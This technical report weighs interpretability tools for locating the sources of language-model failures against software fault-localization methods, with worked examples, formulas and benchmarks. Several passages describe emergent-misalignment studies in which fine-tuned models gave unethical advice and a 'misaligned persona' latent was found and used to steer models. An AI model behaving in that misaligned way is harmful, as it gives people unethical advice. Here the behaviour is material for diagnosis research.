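# Judging Interpretability-Based Debugging by the Standards of Software Fault Localization

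## What software fault localization does and how it maps onto a model

Fault localization is the part of debugging that involves finding the place in a program that makes it go wrong. Software researchers have spent decades automating that search. A typical tool takes a faulty program and its tests and returns a list of statements, ranked by how suspicious each one looks. Researchers evaluate these tools on programs whose faults they already know. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has recently produced tools with a similar purpose. When a language model gives an unwanted answer, these tools point to some part of the model's internals as the source. Since both kinds of tool try to locate the source of a failure, the evaluation methods developed for fault localization can also be used for interpretability tools, to the extent that the two situations are alike.

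### Failure, fault and fix

A failure is a wrong output that somebody observes, and a fault is the defect in the code that produces it. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) places the error between the two. An error is an incorrect state of the running program, such as a variable that holds the wrong value. A fault can exist without ever causing a failure. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) gives three conditions for a failure to appear: the run has to reach the fault, the program's state has to become incorrect there, and the incorrect state has to reach the output.

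Debugging has two steps, locating the fault and fixing it. A programmer can often choose among several fixes for the same fault, such as correcting the bad line or rewriting the whole function around it.

For a language model, the failure is an unwanted completion (the text the model produces in response to a prompt). The fault is the internal state responsible for that text, or the stored numbers behind that state. The fix is a change to the model that removes the behavior. This notion of a fault is much less precise than "line 6 is wrong", which causes much of the trouble with the comparison.

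### A ranked list from six tests

Spectrum-based localization, the most studied family of techniques, needs only each test's pass or fail result and a record of which parts of the program the test executed. This record is called the program's spectrum. Abou Assi and colleagues illustrate the method with a common example, a function that should return the median of three numbers x, y and z.

```
1   m = z
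2   if (y < z)
3       if (x < y)
4           m = y
5       else if (x < z)
6           m = y        (fault: should be m = x)
7   else
8       if (x > y)
9           m = y
10      else if (x > z)
11          m = x
12  return m
```

Six tests exercise the function, and only the last one fails.

| Test | x, y, z | Lines executed | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 3, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 12 | 3 | pass |
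| t2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 12 | 2 | pass |
| t3 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 7, 8, 9, 12 | 2 | pass |
| t4 | 5, 5, 5 | 1, 2, 7, 8, 10, 12 | 5 | pass |
| t5 | 5, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 12 | 4 | pass |
| t6 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 12 | 1 (should be 2) | fail |

Four counts now describe each line. Let ef be the number of failing tests that execute the line and nf the number of failing tests that do not. Let ep and np be the same two counts among the passing tests. A formula turns the counts into a suspiciousness score. Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, use this one:

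Tarantula = [ef / (ef + nf)] / [ef / (ef + nf) + ep / (ep + np)]

It sets the share of failing tests that run the line against the share of passing tests that run it. Their reason for a graded score is that most faulty statements also run in some passing tests, so a tool that simply discards every line a passing test has touched will often discard the fault. Ochiai, a coefficient that software researchers borrowed from molecular biology, uses three of the four counts:

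Ochiai = ef / √[(ef + nf) × (ef + ep)]

This score reaches 1 only when every failing test executes the line and no passing test does. One failing and one passing test execute line 6, so its score is 1 / √(1 × 2) = 0.707. Line 5 has one failing and two passing tests, which gives 1 / √3 = 0.577. Line 3 has one failing and three passing tests, which gives 1 / √4 = 0.5. Sorting the lines by score produces the list a programmer would read.

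| Place | Line | ef | ep | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.577 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 4 to 6 | 1, 2, 12 | 1 | 5 | 0.408 | 0.500 |
| 7 to 12 | 4, 7 to 11 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |

The faulty line ranks first under both formulas, although its score stays below 1 because test t1 runs it and still passes. The formulas agree on the order here, but a larger test suite can affect their scores differently. Adding 95 passing tests that never reach line 6 would raise its Tarantula score from 0.833 to 0.990, because a smaller share of passing tests would then run the line. Its Ochiai score would stay at 0.707, because that formula doesn't count passing tests that miss the line.

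Line 5 is correct but ranks second because every run that reaches line 6 must first execute line 5. The score measures how closely a line's execution correlates with failure, so a correct line near the fault can also score high.

Mutation-based localization tries to go beyond association by altering one statement, rerunning the tests and recording which results change. The method assumes, as *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains, that altering a faulty statement tends to make failing tests pass, while altering a correct statement tends to make passing tests fail. In the median function, changing line 6 to m = x makes t6 pass and breaks no other test, while changing line 1 to m = x only breaks t5. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2018) describes two versions of this method. MUSE counts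 a failing test only if the alteration makes it pass, whereas Metallaxis counts it if its output changes at all, even to another wrong value.

Faults are harder to locate in real programs than in a twelve-line function. Zou and colleagues ran seven families of techniques on 357 real faults from five Java projects, whose faulty versions averaged 138,000 lines of code. The spectrum-based family did best, placing about 44 percent of the faults among the first ten statements of its list. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) reports that automatic repair tools still commonly start from spectrum-based scores, but de Souza and colleagues found that software companies rarely used them. Fault localization therefore offers interpretability its experience of measuring such tools more than a record of solved debugging problems.

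### What there is to rank inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Training sets the model's weights, which are stored numbers that stay the same from one prompt to the next. When the model runs, it uses the weights to compute activations, which are new numbers specific to each prompt.

The model computes in layers, each with two main kinds of unit. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Neurons, in the feed-forward part of the layer, respond to patterns at a single position. Both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can estimate how much each unit contributed to an output. This is called attribution. In this report, "component" means any internal unit that a tool can rank, such as a neuron,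 a head, a whole layer, or a weight.

A researcher has to construct one further kind of component, the latent. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to networks representing more concepts than they have neurons, by spreading each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to undo this mixing. It turns the activation vector from one place in the model into a list of numbers, typically 16 to 128 times as long, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training penalizes both the squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors and the total size of the numbers in the list. The second penalty pushes most of the list to zero for any given input. Each entry that remains is a latent, and it corresponds to one direction in the model's activations.

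Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. For example, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on wrong answers in a narrow field, such as car maintenance, led it to give unethical advice on unrelated subjects. One latent became notably more active after this training. Among ordinary texts, quotations from morally questionable characters activated it most, so the researchers called it the "misaligned persona" latent.

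Researchers can also intervene on a component. Ablation means replacing the component's activation with zero or an average value and seeing what changes. Activation patching means replacing it with the value from another run. Steering means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations or subtracting it.

### The correspondence

With these terms in place, most of the vocabulary of software debugging has a counterpart.

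| In a program | In a language model | Role in debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Test, passing or failing | Completion, acceptable or unwanted | The outcome to explain |
| Statement | Component | The suspect |
| Coverage: which statements ran | Activation: how strongly each component responded | Evidence from observing |
| Mutation of a statement | Ablation of a component | Evidence from intervening |
| Patch to the code | Edit to the model | The fix |

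Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mind the Gaps* that current methods for repairing language models inherit the software pipeline of attributing a failure to components and updating the highest-ranked ones. Activation patching resembles delta debugging, a software technique that de Souza and colleagues describe. The tool compares the variables of a passing run with those of a failing run and narrows the differences to a minimal set that produces the failure.

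Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) made the most literal transfer in *DeepFault*, where they computed Tarantula and Ochiai scores for the neurons of six small image classifiers, the largest with about 1.25 million parameters. A neuron counted as "executed" when its activation exceeded a threshold, and a misclassified image counted as a failing test. To check the ranking, they took images the network classified correctly and altered them slightly to raise the activations of the top-ranked neurons, then did the same for randomly chosen neurons. On one network for handwritten digits, accuracy on the altered images was 20 percent with ten neurons chosen by Ochiai and 75 percent with ten random ones.

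That comparison with random neurons is a strength of the study, and it shows that the scores pick out neurons with unusually large effects on the output. It cannot show that those neurons caused the original misclassifications, since nobody knew the true causes. The scores are also easy to adapt to other domains. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) applies them to a robot's workspace, scoring small cubes of space instead of program statements.

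### Where the correspondence fails

A line of code either runs or does not, but most neurons in a language model have some activation on every input, so nearly all of them are like line 1 in the median function. Any component that is active in all six runs gets an Ochiai score of 0.408 whether it matters or not, so these components all tie. An activation threshold breaks the tie, but the ranking then depends on where the researcher sets it. Latents are more like lines of code, since most of them are at zero on any given input. However, Zhang and colleagues caution that high activation does not show that the model needed the component, because a later layer may cancel its contribution.

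The list of suspects is less fixed in a model than in a program, where every programmer who opens a file sees the same lines. Two researchers who train sparse autoencoders on the same model can get different lists of latents, depending on the layer, the length of the list and the strength of the penalties. *Methodological disaster zone*, a web commentary from Stanford, reports a complaint that training these autoencoders is more art than science. Zhang and colleagues note that broad, frequent concepts can crowd out specific ones during training, and that the rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly. If the fault lies in something the autoencoder failed to capture, no ranking of its latents can contain it, just as a coverage tool that silently skipped some lines could not locate a fault in them.

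Software researchers can check a ranking against the fix that programmers made. For each fault, Defects4J, the collection that Zou and colleagues used, holds a faulty version and a fixed version of the project, and the difference between them shows where the fault was. A language model that misbehaves after ordinary training has no comparable record. Developers may train the misbehavior away, but further training can change weights throughout the model, and comparing the weights before and after then doesn't identify a particular location. This is probably the most serious gap, because researchers can't score a ranking without a known answer.

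Ablation is cruder than mutation because it mostly removes things, while a mutation can replace wrong code with right code. In the median function, if line 6 is deleted, t6 returns 3, which is still wrong, and t1 returns 5 and begins to fail. Anyone who judged lines by whether deleting them helps would therefore miss the program's only faulty line. Ablation could likewise miss a model component that does a necessary job badly.

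Programs and models also differ in how a passing signal relates to its source. Suppose a programmer halts the median function just before line 12 and sets m to the correct value. Test t6 now passes, even though line 12 is correct and only passes along what line 6 computed. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for language models, where a component can look critical in the activations because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier components, even if its own weights don't hold the behavior. To address this, the method uses two versions of a model, one of them with extra training in following instructions. It copies a single component's weights from the trained version into the other, keeps the input fixed, and measures how much of the trained version's internal response to an instruction returns. For instruction following, the method identified components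 in early layers as likely sources, and attention heads in the middle layers as places that collect and route the signal. A tool that ranks components by activations alone could easily put those attention heads first.

The place to repair a model can also differ from the place a tool identifies. Gu and colleagues studied three code-writing models that kept using outdated library interfaces. For each failure, they compared the neurons that attribution ranked highest with the neurons best able to carry a correction. The overlap was only 0.15 to 0.20 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both sets. At that level, two sets of equal size share between a quarter and a third of their neurons. Eniser and colleagues had already doubted that a single defective neuron was worth looking for, arguing that a network's decision combines the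 effects of many.

Despite these differences, the comparison is still useful. The formulas need adjusting before they can be applied to a model, but the requirement behind them, that a tool should rank the true fault near the top of its list, applies unchanged as long as somebody can find out what the true fault was.

### Debugging as the aim of interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about what their work is for. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work by finding ever simpler and more faithful circuits. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that a researcher proposes as the mechanism of a behavior. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that a team at Google DeepMind has turned from that kind of reverse engineering to problems of direct practical importance, using proxy tasks to measure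 progress. A third position is that the field should aim at debugging.

An explanation can be easy to follow and sound right, yet fail when somebody intervenes on the mechanism it describes. Aiming purely for scientific understanding avoids this problem but makes no use of the fact that people build models and can permanently change them. The case for debugging is that it would require both understanding and control. It would proceed in three stages, each harder than the last.

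The first stage is localization, in which the researcher identifies the mechanism responsible for a behavior and separates it from mechanisms that merely correlate with it. In its strictest form, this includes searching a limited set of inputs for counterexamples, which are cases where the behavior occurs while the mechanism is inactive, or where the mechanism is active and the behavior does not occur. The second stage is intervention, in which the researcher changes the mechanism. The change should remove the behavior on those inputs and leave the model's other behavior on them unchanged. The last stage is certification, a proof that the result holds for every input in the set, including those that nobody tested.

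Advocates of this program do not expect a proof that a model will never produce anything harmful, and they do not think each failure has one privileged cause. Certification depends on formal proof methods that cannot yet handle a whole frontier model, and it may require new designs for attention. The first two stages are much closer to what fault localization and program repair already do.

One objection to localization is that developers can often fix a model without locating the fault. OpenAI's researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, trained it further on secure code, and brought its measured misalignment down to zero with 120 examples. A defender of localization could reply that such a fix shows only that the behavior stopped on the questions tested. It doesn't show what produced the behavior, or whether the same cause could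 produce a different one. The strength of this reply depends on whether interpretability tools can identify the cause.

One way to look for the cause of a model's misbehavior is to compare the model with a well-behaved one and list the latents whose activity differs most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, warn that such latents "need not cause the behavior of interest". Line 5 of the median function likewise ran in every failing test but caused none of the failures. When a tool names an internal concept as the source of a model's misbehavior, that concept may only accompany the cause.

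## How tools rank internal components as causes of a failure

The simplest way to rank a model's components is to compare which ones were active in a misbehaving model and in a well-behaved one, because this requires only a record of activity. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn about this comparison. Most newer methods also estimate how each component affected the output. They differ mainly in how they make that estimate and in what a researcher has to supply first.

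### Ranking by activity

Researchers call this comparison activation difference. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a version of it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to find OpenAI's "misaligned persona" latent. They took a model and a copy that had begun to misbehave after fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialized dataset), and ran both on 44 prompts that bring out the misbehavior. They passed the activations of a middle layer in each model through the same sparse autoencoder. For each latent, they subtracted the average activation in the original model from the average in the fine-tuned one, then sorted the latents by how much they had increased.

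Wang and colleagues used activation difference to narrow the autoencoder's 2.1 million latents to 1,000. They then steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled its misalignment, limiting the steering so that at most 10 percent of the answers became incoherent.

The ranking depends on which well-behaved model is used for comparison. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice exposes a model to medicine as well as to bad advice, and latents for both may become more active. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) therefore compares each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, so that the shared changes cancel out. It covers four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

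Even so, most of the latents at the top of their lists had no evident connection to misalignment. Many responded to the structure of a conversation or to particular tokens. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 candidates per model by reading the latents' descriptions. Steering with a fifth of these made a well-behaved model misaligned, but a latent's rank did not correlate with how well it steered. For three of the models, they also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same shortlist. The average best misalignment rate was 0.2 percent or less for the random latents and 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen ones. Within the shortlist, the descriptions were a better guide than the size of the increase, which is a problem for a method that outputs a ranked list.

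DeepFault, the tool that Eniser and colleagues built for image classifiers, also ranks by activity, but it compares passing and failing inputs to a single model, so it needs no second one. It computes ef, ep, nf and np for each neuron between the input and output layers. It does so separately for each class of image, since images of one class tend to activate similar neurons, and it breaks ties in favor of layers nearer the output. Besides Tarantula and Ochiai, it offers a third formula:

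D* = ef³ / (ep + nf)

Suppose a network misclassifies 20 of 100 images, and a neuron is active on 15 of those failures and on 20 of the 80 successes. Its Ochiai score is 0.57, its Tarantula score 0.75 and its D* score 135. The difference in scale doesn't matter because the scores are used only to rank neurons, but the formulas can also produce different rankings. In the largest network, most of the neurons that D* marked as suspicious were in the early layers, which was not the case for Tarantula. On the three networks for photographs, the neurons selected using D* had about as much effect as random ones.

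Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) object in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* that DeepFault treats neurons one at a time, although a fault in one neuron can spread along a chain of them. Their tool instead ranks pathways through the network. They report that it outperforms DeepFault at generating images that the network misclassifies.

### Latent attribution

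Dupre la Tour and Mossing wanted to rank latents by how much they influence a completion. The direct way would be to replace each latent's activation with its average and measure how much less likely the bad completion becomes. That takes a separate forward pass of the model for each latent, and their autoencoder had about two million latents.

They estimate the result from a gradient instead. The loss of a completion is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, so an unlikely completion has a high loss. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as an activation increases. One backward pass, which works back from the loss through the layers, gives the gradient for every activation at once. The procedure has five steps:

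1. Sample completions of one prompt from the misbehaving model until there is a bad one and a good one. Both can occur because the model chooses its tokens partly at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the bad completion's loss with respect to a middle layer's activations, at each token of the prompt.
3. Score every latent at each token with the formula below, and average the scores over the prompt.
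4. Do the same for the good completion, and subtract its score from the bad one's.
5. Average the differences over many pairs of completions, and sort the latents.

The formula is

score = −(gradient along the latent) × (activation along the latent − its average)

where "along" means the part of the vector that points in the latent's direction. In symbols, δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d), with d for the direction, g for the gradient, a for the activation and ā for the average activation over a large range of prompts. The minus sign makes the score positive when the latent is above its average and raises the probability of the completion.

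Three latents with constructed numbers show how this works. The second column is the activation minus its average.

| Latent | Activation excess | Gradient, bad completion | Gradient, good completion | Score, bad | Score, good | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

Latent A made the bad completion more likely and the good one less likely, so it ranks first. Latent B would rank first by activity, but it influenced neither completion. Latent C made both completions more likely by the same amount, as a latent for the language of the conversation might, so the subtraction cancels its effect.

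Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activation excess is the same for both and only the gradient differs. The final score is therefore the excess multiplied by how much more the latent promotes the bad completion than the other one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish this from ranking by gradient alone, which finds latents that could produce a completion if their activation were increased. Multiplying by the excess limits the list to latents that were active. For the same reason, they recommend using completions that the model itself produced.

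The method needs a good completion to subtract, so it doesn't work on a prompt where the model misbehaves every time. It scores only the prompt's tokens, so it misses a latent that first becomes active during the answer. The formula also uses the latent's direction but not the part of the autoencoder that determines whether the latent is active, so two latents with nearly the same direction will get nearly the same score, even if only one of them was active.

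In both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's case studies, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the model than the top 100 by activation difference did.

### Activation patching and its cheap estimate

Activation patching directly measures a component's influence on the model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved value, and lets the later layers continue from there. The output usually lies between the model's answers to the two prompts. The researcher repeats this for every component and ranks the components by their effects.

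Researchers often measure the effect as a logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. In an invented example, the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris" is 4 for the Colosseum prompt and −4 for the Louvre prompt. If patching one component lowers the difference from 4 to 1, that component has moved the answer three-eighths of the way to the Louvre value. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recommends this measure because a component that raises both logits equally doesn't change it.

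The second prompt determines what patching can find. Replacing "Louvre" with "Colosseum" locates components that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates components that handle language, and may miss the ones that recall the city. To study a failure, a researcher needs a failing prompt and a similar one that the model gets right, and the differences between the two limit which causes can appear on the list.

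Copying activations from the working run into the failing run shows which ones the failure needs, while copying in the other direction shows which are enough to produce it. If a failure requires two components together, replacing either one in the failing run removes the failure, but copying either one alone into the working run does not produce it. If each component is enough by itself, copying either one into the working run produces the failure, but replacing only one in the failing run does not remove it. A researcher who copies in only one direction can therefore miss causes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) also shows that patching one place at a time cannot detect some interactions.

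Patching every component also takes a lot of compute. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum et al., 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Each would need its own forward pass, and a reliable ranking requires averaging over many pairs of prompts.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) × gradient

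The gradient is that of the measured output, such as the logit difference. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. The latent attribution formula is the same calculation, with the average activation in place of the other run's activation. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the estimate for each pair of prompts before averaging, so that a component's positive effects on some pairs and negative effects on others don't cancel out.

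The estimate assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation. According to Zhang and Wang's *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), it is inaccurate where the rest of the network responds nonlinearly. Kramár and colleagues therefore use it to rank components for testing, then apply real activation patching from the top of the list down. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead uses a small number of real patches to adjust the other estimates.

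### Starting from the wrong token

Matched prompts are harder to write for a failure in the middle of a long task than for landmarks. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare two possible next tokens instead of two prompts. Four language models propose the earliest token at which the model's answer went wrong, and human annotators check it. The right token must be one of the most likely alternatives according to the failing model or a stronger one, and must lead to a correct answer when it replaces the wrong token. The wrong token's logit must also exceed the right token's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

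To explain this logit difference, Tan and colleagues trace it backward with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides each unit's relevance among its inputs roughly in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The process continues down to the words of the prompt. States with positive relevance favored the wrong token, and those with negative relevance favored the right one. Linking the states by the relevance that passes between them produces an attribution graph.

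In one case, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, was asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas and wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had strongly negative relevance, as it did in a larger model from the same family, but here it did not. This looks like a useful diagnosis, although it identifies only the instruction the model failed to follow, not the component responsible.

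The procedure applies to a minority of failures. Tan and colleagues found clean token pairs for 17 percent of the failures on a benchmark of long agent tasks, about 20 percent on coding and on following instructions, and 41 percent on mathematics. Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained even with clean pairs. In one, the model correctly computed that 1.0175 to the 20th power is about 1.4, but chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. The graphs treat the whole activation vector at one layer and token as a single unit, and Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining such errors requires tracing individual neurons. They judged by inspection whether a graph explained a failure because they had no independent record of its cause.

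### Ranking the connections

Some methods rank the connections (edges) between components and keep the important ones as a circuit. For debugging, this could help distinguish the source of a signal from a component that passes it on. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same result whether component A affects the output only through B, or affects it directly while B merely strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching a single connection can distinguish these cases.

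Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) works backward from the output. It replaces the activation on each edge with its value from another run, and removes the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit, but ACDC does not rank them. It is also slow because it requires a separate forward pass for every edge, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes.

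In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) apply the attribution-patching formula to every edge, sort the edges by absolute score, and keep a chosen number from the top. They tested this method, called edge attribution patching, on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already found by hand. One task was to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. The ranking recovered the known circuit better than ACDC on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third. Syed and colleagues suggest using the ranking first, then running ACDC on the edges it keeps.

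This is one of the few tests that check a ranking against an answer researchers prepared in advance, but the hand-made circuits are imperfect. A tool would lose points for finding a real edge that people had missed. The models also perform these tasks well, so the circuits describe how a model gets something right.

### Learning the ranking

The methods so far calculate each component's score separately. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a method of the same name that learns all the scores together by testing sets of components. It needs a dataset of paired prompts, like those used for activation patching, with the expected answer to each prompt.

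Every component starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the method picks a pair of prompts and a random budget k, the number of components that may keep their own activations. It converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. With four components and a budget of 2, the weights all start at 0.5, and after training they might be 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. A component with a weight of 0.9 passes on 90 percent of its own activation and 10 percent of its activation from the other prompt. The method then measures how well the model still gives the original answer, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to improve the result.

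Because the budget keeps changing, the same scores have to work for small and large sets. The best ten components are always among the best twenty, so the final scores form a ranking. Earlier methods that learn such scores usually require separate training for each set size, which Arora and colleagues estimate takes about 50 times as much compute.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of such tools, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components and replaces the activations of the rest with values from a second prompt. It then measures how far the logit of the original answer exceeds that of the other answer, scaled so that 1 matches the full model. The score is the area under the curve of these values as the share of components kept grows from 0.1 percent to 100 percent.

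A ranking whose reduced models matched the full model at every size would therefore score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the reduced models often favored the answer far more strongly than the full model did, presumably because the ranking leaves out components that push the model toward the other answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and that large sets dominate it, so even a random order scores about 0.25. They add a second measure that counts how often a reduced model still favors the original answer and gives small sets more weight. On that measure, their method comes first or close behind integrated gradients, an older technique that averages the gradient over many steps between the two prompts. The method's lead is real, but the 5.6 overstates its advantage in finding a small responsible set.

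The learned scores describe a behavior across a whole dataset, so they do not explain a particular failure. A variant ranks the weight changes between two versions of a model, and Arora and colleagues used it to trace one trained behavior to 1 or 2 percent of the weights. That variant could suit a developer who knows a model started to misbehave after an update.

### Requirements, costs and kinds of evidence

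| Method | What the researcher needs | Cost of a full ranking | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | Two related models, an autoencoder | A forward pass per prompt in each model | Presence |
| DeepFault | Passing and failing inputs, an activation threshold | A forward pass per input | Presence |
| Latent attribution | Good and bad completions of one prompt, an autoencoder | A backward pass per completion | Estimated influence |
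| Activation patching | Matched prompts | A forward pass per component for each pair | Measured influence |
| Attribution patching, for components or edges | Matched prompts | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair | Estimated influence |
| Contrastive relevance propagation | A wrong token and a right one | One backward pass, and more for a graph | Estimated influence |
| ACDC | Matched prompts, a threshold | A forward pass per edge | Measured influence |
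| Matryoshka attribution | A dataset of matched prompts | Thousands of training steps | Learned influence of sets |

The table doesn't include training the autoencoder, which both latent-based methods require for each model and layer. It also doesn't include human work, which is considerable for the token pairs and for reading hundreds of latent descriptions.

In terms of software fault localization, the methods that measure presence are spectrum-based, and activation patching and ACDC are closer to mutation-based methods. The gradient methods predict the result of a change without making it. Evidence of influence is stronger than evidence of presence but does not identify a fault, as line 12 of the median function showed.

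These methods all also need a success to compare with the failure, much as spectrum-based tools need passing tests. For latent attribution and patching, the success must come from the same prompt or a very similar one. If the model fails on every version of the prompt tried, those methods have nothing to subtract or copy. Activation difference still works if a well-behaved version of the model exists, but it offers the weakest evidence about the cause.

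## Building a set of failures whose causes are known

To judge whether a ranking is right, an evaluator needs a reference answer, a record of the fault's location that doesn't come from the tool under test. The evaluator should write it down before running the tool. People can find a plausible reason why almost any highly ranked component is at fault, so an answer chosen afterward tends to agree with the tool.

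Software researchers usually derive the reference answer from a bug fix. Interpretability researchers rarely have a comparable fix, so they plant a fault in a model or work backward from a failure that arose on its own. Planting gives a more exact answer, but experience with software shows that planted faults can mislead researchers about which tools work.

### From a bug fix to a reference answer

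Developers often make other changes while fixing a bug, so the difference between the old and new versions of a program may contain much more than the fault. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues started from 1,179 changes that developers of five Java projects had marked as bug fixes. For 836 of them, both versions of the program compiled. For 437, at least one test failed because of the fault and passed after the fix. The researchers then read each remaining fix and separated it from new features and tidying. Two people reviewed every case independently, and a third settled disagreements. This left 357 faults, 30 percent of the starting number.

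Such a collection contains only faults that a test can reproduce and a reviewer can isolate. It excludes intermittent faults and faults that developers fixed during a redesign. Any tool's results on the collection apply to the kinds of faults it includes.

An isolated fix still doesn't settle which lines a tool should report. Pearson, Campos and colleagues worked out rules for this in *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (2017), using a larger version of the collection with 395 faults from six projects. The standard evaluation method assumed one wrong statement per fault, but 76 percent of real fixes span several statements. They therefore scored each tool under three rules, which required it to report any one of the faulty statements, half of them, or all of them. The first rule suits a programmer who can find the rest of the fault after seeing one part of it.

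DStar, a version of the D* formula with an exponent of 2, placed the fault among the first ten statements in 39 percent of cases when finding any one faulty statement was enough, and in 23 percent when the tool had to find them all. Across the spectrum-based techniques, the rule for what counts as finding the fault accounted for about 150 times as much variation in the scores as the choice of formula, the focus of most earlier research.

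About 30 percent of real fixes, including some that span several statements, only add code, so the faulty program contains no wrong statement for a tool to find. In Google's Closure compiler, for example, a function made a series of checks, each returning true for one kind of expression, and the developers had left out the check for deleting a property. They later added it after two existing checks, but it would have worked equally well before or between them. For every fault of this kind, Pearson and colleagues listed by hand all the places where the missing code could go and gave a tool credit as soon as it reported any of them.

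Some faults lie in code that a tool never ranks. About 3 percent of the real faults involved only declarations, which don't execute, and 10 percent involved a statement that runs but couldn't be altered by the mutation-based tools. Pearson and colleagues added every unranked statement to the end of the tool's list, so faults in those statements lowered its score. Excluding those faults would have made the tools seem more effective than they were.

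These rules apply to language models with some adjustment. If three attention heads together produce a failure, the evaluator has to decide whether a tool must identify one of them or all three. If a tool ranks the latents of a sparse autoencoder, the evaluator can add the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct as the last item in the ranking. A fault in that part then counts as a poor result for the tool instead of being left out of the test.

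Missing code is harder to translate to models, where the equivalent is a failure that occurs because the model never learned a mechanism the task requires. When the small Qwen model wrote a comma despite an instruction not to, the word "commas" in the instruction had too little influence on the choice. Perhaps no component malfunctioned, and a connection that a larger model has was absent or too weak. Tools that rank components by activity or attribution cannot list one that is absent. The reference answer would have to be a set of places where a change could supply the missing mechanism, and nobody can identify those places directly from the model the way Pearson and colleagues identified them from source code.

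### Whether people agree on a fault's location

A reference answer taken from a fix assumes that other competent people would locate the fault in the same place. *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with 27 real bugs in find and grep, two widely used C programs. Twelve participants, eleven of them professional programmers, received a short bug report, the faulty code and a failing test for each bug. They worked independently, named the code locations they needed to explain the failure, and wrote a fix.

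For most bugs, more than three-quarters of the participants named the same main location. For the middle half of the bugs, between half and two-thirds of participants agreed on a second location, and between a third and a half agreed on a third location. On average, ten of the twelve participants gave essentially the same explanation of a bug, and those who gave a different one were less confident in it. A typical explanation referred to about ten statements, often in several functions.

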